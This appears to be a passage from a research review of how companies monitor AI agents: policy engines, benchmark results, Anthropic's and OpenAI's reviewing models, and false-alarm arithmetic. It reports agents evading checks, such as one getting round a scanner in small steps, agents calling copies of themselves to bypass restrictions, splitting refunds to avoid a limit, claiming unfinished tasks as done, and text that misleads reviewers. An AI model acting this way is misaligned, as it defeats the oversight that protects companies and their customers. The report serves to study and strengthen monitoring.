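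Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, they created two harmless runs and three violations: one by a direct tool call, one through a script, and one hidden in an innocent-looking file. A violation counted as corrected only if the agent returned to compliance after the check intervened. The table compares ActPlane with three checks on tool calls and with a version of ActPlane that gave no reasons.

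| Check | Violations corrected (of 114) | Harmless runs wrongly disturbed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges each call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| Data labels on tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The checks on tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations whether or not it gave the agent reasons. When it named the broken rule and explained how to comply, the agent corrected itself after 98% of detections, compared with 31% after a generic refusal. This measure depends on the agent's cooperation, but a refusal can prevent harm even without it, so the figure of 27 may understate what ActPlane achieves when it gives no reasons.

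ActPlane also disturbed 18 of the harmless runs (24%), in 17 cases because a language model had translated a rule too broadly. Rules that were too narrow made ActPlane miss violations. After the model revised its rules once, ActPlane caught 26 of the 28 violations it had failed to correct, but the model had based the revisions on those same runs. Speed was less of a problem, as ActPlane slowed the tested workloads by at most 8.4%.

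### What a fixed rule can express

Fixed rules work reliably when the deciding facts are in the call or in events the engine has recorded. They can enforce a payment limit, a list of recipients or a ban on deleting a folder. An engine that stores earlier calls could also require the support agent to confirm a customer's identity before giving out an address.

Rules that depend on words such as "necessary" or "appropriate" are much harder to write this way. A fixed rule also can't help when a permitted action is a bad choice. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid options. Progent would allow the purchase, since the task is to buy one of those options. A rule that names a particular program fails if the agent uses another program to do the same thing.

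A clear rule can also fail because the fact it depends on is in a system the engine doesn't check, such as a personnel system or a contract database.

### Violations the agent cannot see

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) of Atlassian, a workplace software company, studied what agents do in that situation. In their opening example, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files in the folder: a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet is a staffing plan that only HR and managers may see, and someone in HR had put it in the folder temporarily. The user meant no harm, and nothing in the folder showed that the file was restricted.

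The PhantomPolicy benchmark contains 60 violations of this sort in eight categories and 60 safe cases. The safe cases involve similar actions with a permitted recipient or document, so a check that blocked everything would fail half the benchmark.

| Category | What goes wrong | Violations | Safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context boundary | Content from an internal conversation goes to an outsider | 8 | 5 |
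| Text-output leakage | The user types confidential facts, and the agent puts them in a message | 8 | 9 |
| Oversharing | The agent shares a whole folder that includes a restricted file | 8 | 10 |
| Audience restriction | The recipient is outside the group allowed to see a document | 8 | 7 |
| High-value resource protection | The agent deletes or forwards something important, such as emails about a live legal case | 8 | 7 |
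| Accumulated session leakage | A confidential document read earlier feeds into a later message | 7 | 7 |
| Temporal validity | The recipient has left, or their contract has ended | 7 | 9 |
| Cross-context dataflow | A confidential document goes to the outside party it concerns | 6 | 6 |

The invented company has 30 contacts and 40 documents. Three of the contacts are called John Chen: an outside lawyer who no longer acts for the company, another who does, and a manager on the legal team. The tools return ordinary business data without sensitivity labels or the status of contacts, and no file has "confidential" in its name.

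Wu and Gong ran five models on all 120 cases and instructed the models to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions. People then read all 600 trajectories, because a model might not behave as a case's designers expected. They changed 32 of the original labels.

The models committed a violation in 286 of 300 runs (95%) of the risky cases, ranging from 54 of 60 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 59 of 60 each for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. They also committed violations in 18 of 300 runs of the safe cases. Because the models could not look up the deciding facts, these numbers mostly measure how readily an agent does what a user asks. Wu and Gong acknowledge that a more cautious instruction would probably have lowered them.

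Adding the company's general rules to the instructions reduced violations in the risky cases to 122 of 300, or 41%. The effect varied greatly by model, with violations falling to 15 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. The models still couldn't identify which people or files the rules applied to, so the improvement presumably came from greater caution in general. Wu and Gong counted violations but not refusals in the safe cases, so their figures don't show how much harmless work this caution prevented.

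Wu and Gong also tried data loss prevention (DLP), which scans outgoing material for sensitive content. Their simple version looked for sums of money, percentages and words such as "salary". It blocked 40% of the violations and raised five false alarms. Commercial DLP products also use labels and information about the organisation, and Wu and Gong say their version doesn't represent those products.

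### Trying the action on a model of the company

Wu and Gong's method, Sentinel, gives the missing facts to the checking program instead of the agent. It stores the company's people, documents, projects and groups as a network, with details such as whether a contact is still active and who may see each document. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel makes the corresponding change in a temporary copy of this network, then tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. Sentinel blocks the action if the result breaks any of four of these conditions, and asks the user to confirm if it breaks any of the other three.

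In one case, the agent reads an overview written for partners, then an internal financial report. The user asks it to email a summary of both to Tom, who works for a partner. In the temporary copy, Sentinel adds a link from each document to Tom. The first link is acceptable because partners may see the overview. The second breaks a condition because the report is internal and Tom works outside the company, so Sentinel blocks the email.

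Sentinel can do this without reading the summary, so it would also block one that used nothing from the report. To catch confidential facts that the user types in, it searches the email for exact sums and percentages from confidential documents, so rounding a figure could be enough to avoid detection.

The retailer could express its supplier rule in the same way. Each supplier in the network would have an entry for its agreement and the date it expires. The check would then use the current contract record instead of a list copied into a rule.

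Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 violations that people had identified in the five models' runs, a recall of 88%, and raised five false alarms. For ten of the 37 missed violations, it asked the user to confirm the action. Counting those as caught would raise recall to 91%, but the user who wanted to share the onboarding folder would probably have said yes. The paper is inconsistent about whether a question about a harmless action counts as a false alarm, so the number of needless interruptions is unclear.

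Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no mistakes if its network contains every relevant fact and its conditions capture every rule correctly. This is close to saying that a correct rule applied to correct facts gives a correct answer. PhantomPolicy supplied all the facts, and Sentinel still made mistakes because its conditions didn't cover every situation. Wu and Gong also prove that adding a condition never makes Sentinel allow something it blocked before, although a new condition can still cause false alarms.

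Real companies won't have all the facts. Wu and Gong removed people and documents from the network at random and found that average recall fell to 87% when 90% of them remained and to 52% when half did. Removing the labels that separate internal from external people and documents reduced recall to 40%, while removing the audience labels reduced it only to 90%. A company with limited time should therefore start by recording which people and documents are internal. These tests started from a recall of 100%, which doesn't match the 88% in the main test, so they are better evidence of which facts matter than of the recall a company would get.

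The same two people designed the benchmark's categories and the conditions that detect them. Nobody has shown that Sentinel does as well on violations that someone else devised.

### Microsoft's Risky Agents policy

Companies can already buy a product that sounds similar. Microsoft's customer notice *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) describes a "Risky Agents" policy in Purview, its data security and compliance software. Microsoft says it will deploy the policy automatically for all agents on Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two of its platforms for building agents. The notice also lists Agent 365 among the platforms where Purview can detect risky activity, but doesn't include it in the automatic deployment.

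The policy raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds. A company can adjust the thresholds or delete the policy. The notice doesn't name the activities the policy scores. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for agents* (2026), an entry in its product plans, announces indicators and a risk score built for agents but doesn't list the indicators.

Microsoft explains in more detail how its software scores employees. The software starts evaluating a person after a triggering event, such as a resignation or a serious DLP alert. It then scores indicators the company has selected, such as copying files to personal cloud storage or sharing them with unauthorised outsiders, and compares the activity with thresholds.

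A separate Purview template, "Risky AI usage", applies this approach to agents. According to Microsoft's training page *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, the template detects prompt injection attacks and sensitive information in prompts and responses, and an event such as data exfiltration starts the scoring. The company itself must add each agent to the template, and an agent that has not been added produces no risk signal there, even if it sends data out.

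The Risky Agents policy, despite its name, seems closer to the baselines and running totals described earlier than to a check of a company's own rules. An agent that sends one customer's address to a supplier without an agreement might never reach a threshold. Microsoft's claim that agents resemble human insiders working at machine speed is a sales argument, and the notice gives no figures for recall or false alarms.

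A public preview began in December 2025. Microsoft (2026) later postponed the start of the general release for the third time, scheduling the release for between mid-June and the end of July 2026. In June, it still listed the version for US government customers as in development.

### Guessing what the user wants

A DLP scan might block a courier's spreadsheet because it contains customers' addresses, although the courier needs them to deliver parcels. Some newer checks therefore infer the purpose of a task and allow whatever data and tools it seems to need. Supporters of these checks argue that no fixed rule suits every task. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent asked to email Alice an update must be able to send email, while an agent asked to summarise unread messages doesn't need to. If the second agent tries to send an email, it may be following a hidden instruction.

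Progent's results support this argument in the case of prompt injection. Rules that a language model wrote from the user's request alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. Progent can also update the rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. Updates that would do so need approval, and they made up only 6% of all updates.

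Approval can come from a person or an automatic setting. The best-known result, 1.0%, came from a setting that approved every expansion, so it depended on the language model's guesses, which nobody reviewed. When people reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

These checks rely on the user's request, which is weak evidence of what that user should be allowed to do. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest. The support employee in the earlier example, who asks for every customer's contact details "for a satisfaction survey", would get rules that permit the theft. An honest purpose isn't enough either. Everyone in PhantomPolicy has a legitimate reason for their request, so a check that considered only the purpose would probably have given David Liu the whole folder.

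Rules guessed from a task description can also block harmless work. Zheng and colleagues had a language model write ActPlane rules for 361 workplace and personal assistant tasks from their descriptions alone. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and the rules stopped it in 78 of these. But the rules also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without them. Unlike AgentDojo's requests, these tasks were designed to lead the agent into unsafe actions, so the descriptions often named the files or commands to restrict.

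The two approaches can work together if the fixed rules take priority. Progent lets a company write permanent rules and applies them before any rules inferred from the task. An inferred rule can't allow a call that a permanent one forbids. The warehouse agent could then send the spreadsheet only if the courier is on the approved list and the task involves deliveries.

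## Can a language model review what an agent did?

Suppose a customer tells the online retailer that her new sofa arrived scratched, and she asks for a refund. The retailer lets its support agent refund up to $500 and requires a manager's approval for anything larger. A policy engine checks each tool call against that limit.

| Step | What the agent does | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's order for a $1,200 sofa | Allowed: it is her order |
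| 2 | Reads the refund rules, including the $500 limit | Allowed: the agent may read them |
| 3 | Refunds $450 for "damage" | Allowed: below $500 |
| 4 | Refunds $450 for "late delivery" | Allowed: below $500 |
| 5 | Refunds $300 as "goodwill" | Allowed: below $500 |
| 6 | Emails the customer that she has her money back | Allowed: it is her address |

Every step passes, yet the agent has paid out $1,200 without a manager's approval. Anyone who reads the whole trajectory can see that the agent got around the limit, because the customer complained only of a scratch and the agent split the refund right after reading the limit. A rule that added up the refunds on each order would also catch this, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand. A reviewing model, a language model that reads a trajectory and judges whether it was acceptable, could apply the general rule that managers approve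 large refunds.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that works alone for hours or days. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, it got around the scanner in steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded that checks on single actions no longer reveal what a model is working towards in such a session.

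A language model can read an agent's whole trajectory and still misjudge it. *ATBench* (2026), a test set of 1,000 agent trajectories, is hard even for strong models and includes sessions in which a risk planted early takes effect several turns later.

### Google's three layers

A company with thousands of sessions a day may not want to pay for a large model to read them all. It can instead use staged review, which starts with a cheap statistical screen, passes the flagged sessions to a reviewing model, and then examines individual tool calls. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google unveiled it at the Cloud Next 26 conference.

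According to Google Cloud, fast statistical and machine learning models first filter out most ordinary traffic and flag unusual sessions. A reviewing model then reads the flagged sessions and explains its verdict on each in plain language. The last layer examines individual tool calls, including the history of their arguments within the conversation. In the retailer's runaway session, the first layer would probably flag the 80 searches. The reviewing model could compare them with the question about one late parcel, and the last layer could find the first search that covered every delayed parcel.

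The service does all this outside the agent's workflow, using its logs and traces. This doesn't slow the agent down, but it means the service can't hold back a harmful call while checking it. Its detectors cover general threats such as misused tools, abused privileges, endless loops and agents that depart from their instructions. The refund session might count as a departure from instructions if they included the $500 limit. However, the statistical screen probably wouldn't flag six calls with ordinary amounts, and the reviewing model would then never read the session.

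Google Cloud's documentation gives no accuracy figures for any of the layers. Even so, simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the screen:

Recall of the whole system = recall of the screen × recall of the reviewing model on what the screen flags

If the screen flags 60% of the bad sessions and the reviewing model recognises 90% of those, the system finds 54%. A perfect reviewing model would raise this only to 60%. A company can estimate how many bad sessions the screen misses by also sending the reviewing model a random sample of unflagged sessions. If the model finds two real problems in a sample of 1,000 from 50,000 unflagged sessions, the screen has probably missed about 100.

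### What a second look removes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a staged reviewer that checks actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run, and gives figures for it. Fixed rules let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them within the project. A model reviews the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

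| Test | After the quick answer | After the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 invented attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the quick answer had caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

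In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer of the sofa session could make the same mistake by treating "please refund her" as permission to skip the manager.

Auto mode did much worse in a harsher test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of the experiment, reports that auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. Fixed rules let some of these through before the reviewing model saw them, but the miss rate was still 70% among actions of the kind the model reviews. The experiment used 128 constructed scenarios that varied the risk and the number of objects affected.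 Another Claude model judged the actions, and people checked its work. The results therefore don't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, but they suggest that the 17% depends heavily on which cases Anthropic collected.

People may do worse still when they have to approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. They were also clicking through a stream of requests, whereas an analyst who investigates one flagged session has more time and a reason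 to be suspicious.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to review what its internal coding agents do. In March 2026, it said this monitoring covered 99.9% of their traffic, and that most of the rest came from local or custom set-ups. The reviewing model was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. The reviewer sees everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes before acting). People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

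AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI collected tens of millions of interactions over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by employees' deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It found, for example, agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. If the total was 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 interactions. Neither this ratio nor Salesforce's 30 alerts a day shows how many problems went undetected.

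The best evidence about what the monitor misses is that it flagged every case that employees had reported themselves. Those cases were probably easier to catch, because employees report what they notice, such as a deleted folder or a strange message. If agents caused 100 real problems and employees noticed and reported ten, a monitor that flagged those ten and 50 of the others would match every employee report but have an overall recall of only 60%. A small number of reports would also leave recall uncertain even on the problems employees notice, since ten out of ten is consistent with a true recall of about 75%.

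Planting problems as a test could give a better estimate, because the tester knows which ones the monitor missed. But planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model reviewed each step of an agent's work at a simulated support desk. It flagged 44 of 50 sessions that the researchers had altered to stop too early, but only 6 of 13 faulty sessions that the agent had produced by itself.

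OpenAI has since changed the system twice. In July 2026, after its long-running model behaved in unwanted ways, it added a monitor that follows the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session. The monitor alerts the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Alerting the user suits cases where the agent has overreached, but it would not stop a dishonest employee who had told the agent to collect the data. A company worried about such employees would need to alert someone else as well.

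To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says that the safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions and that the misses were all of low severity, but it gives no numbers. It had built the safeguards in response to such failures, so they may be worse at catching new kinds. A company that wants to detect unauthorised access would probably also rate one of the misses as more severe. In that case, the model logged in to other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter machines that belonged to other employees.

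The March figure of 99.9% covered only coding traffic. In August, after the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was extending the monitoring to training and evaluation, aiming to cover every use of a model that has tools. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags suspicious activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It also claims that the new system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the intrusion, but it made that claim in hindsight.

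### Facts that the trajectory does not contain

Like a policy engine, a reviewing model needs the fact that determines whether the agent violated a policy. Suppose a customer asks the support agent for the delivery address on her account, and the agent answers "14 Mill Lane". If that address belongs to somebody else, the agent has disclosed another customer's data, but the conversation looks the same as a correct one.

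Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, worked out how well any reviewer could do with a single record of this kind. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that the reviewer blocks and the share of harmless answers that it approves. Guessing scores 50%. The limit is:

Best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaks and harmless answers look. It is 0 when they look the same, as with the address, so no reviewer can do better than guessing. It is 1 when they never look alike, for example when the agent answers the question about an address with "O+", a blood type, and the error is visible in the reply itself.

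Xu tested nine language models on questions about 40 kinds of personal data. When leaks and harmless answers looked the same, the models guessed, and no reviewer could have done better. When every leak was obvious because the value did not suit the question, a 20-line program scored 100% but the models averaged 60.9%. In a follow-up test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the question raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and better ones may not need that instruction.

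Supplying the missing fact helps most when the instructions also say how to use it. Models given the customer's true details, but not told to compare them with the reply, averaged 68.2%. Six models that received both made no mistakes. The retailer could therefore attach the current customer's record to each trajectory and tell the reviewing model to compare the two. Models did no better than guessing when asked to imagine what the agent would have said in other circumstances. For a similar reason, one session cannot show whether an agent behaves differently when it believes someone is watching.

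Extra context has also helped a deployed product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving its reviewing model more information, such as whether a code repository was public or private. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated auto mode caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

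A language model needs less help checking some rules than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, an automatic trajectory checker, and reports that it was most reliable for rules whose violations are directly visible in the trajectory. These include the identity check but not the supplier rule.

### Long sessions and their cost

The runaway session would be too long for many reviewing models to read in full. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 50 tokens per customer record, the database's replies alone would come to 2 million tokens. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of agents using models built to accept 1 million to 2 million tokens could drop by more than half at 100,000. The study tested agents doing tasks, not reviewing, and its models are now about a year old, but a reviewing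 model has similar difficulty keeping track of a long text.

Most tests of reviewing models don't cover very long sessions. According to *RePolicy* (2026), the trajectories in ATBench, which is meant to test long sessions, average about nine turns and 3,950 tokens. The runaway session would be about 500 times as long.

The retailer could shorten the trajectory by replacing each page of results with "500 customer records returned". The 80 searches would then fit easily, and the excess would be easier to see. But the shortened version, like a metadata-only log, would not show if a record belonged to the wrong customer.

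Another option is to review each call separately, but then the false alarms multiply. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests automatic policy checks, gives the formula for a session of *n* calls if each call independently has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm:

Probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Sessions in AgentPolicyForge's test average about 15 calls. At that length, a reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls would flag about 14% of harmless sessions, and at 100 calls it would flag 63%. AgentPolicyForge reduces these false alarms with a second check. The reviewer must quote the rule and the evidence for each suspected violation, and the second check rejects findings that rest on optional instructions or on rules that don't apply to the situation.

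Reading the session so far after every step keeps the context but takes far more computation. For a session of 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a reviewing model processes 100,000 tokens if it reads once at the end, and just over 5 million if it rereads everything after each step. Reading after every tenth step would take 550,000 tokens and leave up to nine steps unreviewed at a time. Reusing earlier processing reduces the computation, and Anthropic does this when its reviewing model checks an action a second time. In discussing the July intrusion, OpenAI said that it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring chains of thought.

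Long sessions also make it hard to locate a mistake, which is what Google's last layer is meant to do. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), reviewing models read runs of software tasks, averaging 61 steps, and marked the step where they thought the mistake was. Three models from different lineages chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. The models also differed in how readily they found fault. Two versions of GPT-6 flagged 8 of 10 successful runs, while GPT-5.5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, found no mistake in 11 of the 47 failed ones. A breach of a clear rule may be easier to locate than a programming mistake. Still, an analyst should treat the step that a reviewing model marks as a place to start looking.

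### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

If the agent and the reviewing model are the same language model, the reviewer may accept a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. Models may also favor their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness, presenting the same action either in a new conversation or as something the model had just done in the current one. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a hidden malicious instruction when the change appeared as its own.

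Just telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. The bias came mostly from the layout of the conversation, so a company can reduce it by sending the trajectory to a new session as outside material. Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest when the model had actually produced the action, so a company that tests its reviewer only on stored examples from elsewhere could overestimate how well the reviewer will judge the company's own agent.

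A new session doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model itself, so the natural remedy is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, but the second reviewer adds nothing if it misses the same violations as the first. Studies suggest that language models' mistakes do overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found that mistakes overlap more between models from the same developer.

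Choosing a reviewer from another company might therefore help, but the evidence conflicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much overlap between models from different providers as between models from the same one. Its models compared the quality of answers, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* relied partly on multiple-choice questions, and neither paper tested reviews of agents' work. OpenAI staff say that several models, including older ones, read each of its agents' trajectories. That is sensible, but agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

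The overlap also matters for staged review. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap and expensive models made many of the same mistakes when grading written work, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained little. That result doesn't apply to every design, since Anthropic's two stages cut false alarms sharply even though they use one model. For catching violations, though, a different kind of check will probably add more than another language model. For example, a program that adds up refunds is not affected by an excuse that two reviewing models would both accept.

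### Text that misleads the reviewer

A reviewing model that reads the same hostile email as the agent may also fall for the prompt injection in it. The agent can mislead the reviewer too, for example by describing the third sofa refund as "already approved".

Anthropic's reviewing model therefore receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the data that tools return or the agent's explanations. With this shorter record, the model also missed fewer real cases of overreach, perhaps because the record was easier to read. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the model then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

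Because of these omissions, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. OpenAI's monitor reads the chain of thought, so it can catch an agent that writes down a plan to avoid a restriction, but it is also exposed to any persuasive text the agent writes. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary.

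A separate program at Anthropic scans incoming data for hostile instructions and warns the agent. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, no such attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the tests provide little evidence of what the reviewing model contributed.

A task that no person wanted can also look authorised when one agent starts a helper agent, because the first agent's instruction appears in the helper's record where a user's request would normally be. Anthropic has its reviewing model check the task before the helper starts and read the helper's full list of actions when it finishes.

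The retailer would find Anthropic's method harder to copy. A Claude Code user is normally the programmer whose wishes the agent should follow, but messages to the support desk come from customers, any of whom could be an attacker. The reviewing model still needs those messages to work out why the agent opened a record or paid a refund. The retailer would have to tell the model to treat them as claims to check against the order and the company's rules, and then test whether it does.

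## How many alarms are false?

The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how many sessions are bad. In most companies that number is probably very small, so even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions could raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company's agents produce 18,000 trajectories a day, and two of them contain a real problem. The detector catches 90% of real problems (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless trajectories (its false positive rate). On an average day, it raises:

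Correct alarms = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

False alarms = 17,998 × 0.01 ≈ 180

Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 1.8 out of 181.8, or 1%. An analyst would read about 100 alarms for each real problem. The same calculation works for any detector if *b* is the base rate, the share of all trajectories that are bad:

Precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

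The table shows how precision changes when the base rate stays at 2 in 18,000.

| Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 180 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 2 | 180 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 18 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

Catching every problem barely improves precision, while reducing the false positive rate to a tenth multiplies it by nine.

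Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, first applied this argument to computer security. He assumed, rather than measured, a base rate of two intrusions a day on a small computer network that records a million log entries daily, with each intrusion leaving ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real.

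Axelsson expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Agents could have the same effect. If a company doubles its harmless sessions and the number of attacks stays the same, precision halves. Overreach, however, may grow with the workload, because an agent can misread its task in any session.

### Test scores at a realistic base rate

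Researchers usually test detectors on datasets in which bad sessions are common. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for agents that break their instructions. The best monitor, a language model, had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision was 60% when 8.1% of the sessions were bad, which *StepShield* calls a realistic base rate. If 2 in 18,000 daily sessions were bad, the same monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and have a precision of 0.2%.

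Other monitors have done worse. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports that a language model judging an agent's steps one at a time caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When the model saw three steps at once, it caught 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of safe runs.

A company can also fix the number of alarms in advance and read only the most suspicious sessions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that claim to have finished a task they failed. A simple statistical detector that flagged the top 10% of sessions found 72% of the false claims, and half its alarms were correct. The strongest reviewing model found only 13% at the same flag rate. These figures imply that about 7% of the sessions contained a false claim, which made it possible for half the alarms to be correct. With 18,000 trajectories a day and only two real problems, flagging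 10% would produce 1,800 alarms a day, almost all of them false.

Small tests can't show that a false positive rate is low enough. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a program that checks agents against formal rules raised no alarm on any of the 50 harmless conversations in each case study. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in *n* harmless sessions, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 50 conversations that is 6%, or more than 1,000 false alarms a day in the example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

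### What 610 flagged sessions turned out to be

Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, monitors its own employees' agents and published two accounts of its detector in October 2026. In one, reviewers examined 610 sessions the detector had flagged, looking at the original requests, the agents' actions, the employees' permissions and the outcomes.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
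| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision in this group was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 open cases turn out.

This version of the detector looks for cyber misuse by people, and Snowflake says it is not a general detector of agents that exceed their task. But in some of the 21 confirmed sessions, the agent apparently went beyond the request. Some of these attempts were blocked, while others had real effects.

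The 561 harmless sessions included security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which can involve the same steps as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

Snowflake warns against treating these results as the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved. Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the detector screened to find the 610. The false positive rate would be around 1% if it screened about 60,000 sessions, and around 0.1% if it screened 600,000.

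The same account gives an accuracy of 98.2% for fast decision models but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy is the share of all cases a detector judges correctly, and it is a poor measure when problems are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the invented day.

### The trials with testers and engineers

The other account describes a detector with a wider scope, covering both agents that overreach and people who misuse them. It looks for cyber threats, biological threats and breaches of company policy. A small model screens first, then a stronger model reviews what it flags, using added context such as the employee's role and permissions.

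Snowflake first ran the detector for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from employees whose job is to test the company's systems by attacking them. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by every tester, but it issued no alerts after taking into account what they were authorised to do.

In a separate trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, the detector flagged three people. One alarm was correct because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that resembled network enumeration, in which an attacker lists the machines on a network. Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36.

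| | Review of flagged sessions | Tester trial | Engineer trial | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material screened | Not stated | About 6,000 sessions | About 12,000 trajectories | About 18,000 trajectories a day |
| Flagged | 610 sessions | No alerts after context | 3 people | Under 0.2% of trajectories |
| Confirmed | 21 sessions | None | 1 person | Not stated |

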